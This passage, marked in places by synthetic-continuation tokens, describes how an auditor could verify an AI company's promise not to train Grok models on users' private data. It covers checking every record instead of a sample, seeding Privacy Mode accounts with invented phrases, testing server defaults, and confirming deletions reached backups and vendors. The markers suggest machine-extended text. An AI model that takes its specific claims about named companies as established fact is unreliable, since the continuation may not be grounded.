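Checking a small sample wouldn't be enough. If one record in 10,000 was in the wrong place, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no misplaced records. Software should compare all the records, and people could then examine the mismatches. They would also need to read some of the correctly labelled records, since the Fireworks data contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

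SpaceX could store a file without using it for training, so the auditor would also need the list of data used to train each Grok model since the spring.

To test the current promises, the auditor could open accounts with Privacy Mode on, fill them with invented phrases, and search SpaceXSI's training data for those phrases a few months later. In some accounts, the auditor should make the setting unreadable to see whether the servers default to not training. Asking Grok to repeat the phrases would be a much weaker test, because a model can learn from a sentence without being able to recite it.

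The auditor would also have to check that deletions covered backups, copies held by outside vendors and any data that abuse detectors had flagged. If a finished model had already been trained on confidential records, deleting the files wouldn't remove what it had learned from them. SpaceXSI might have to retrain the model without those records or withdraw it, and either would cost far more than deleting the files.
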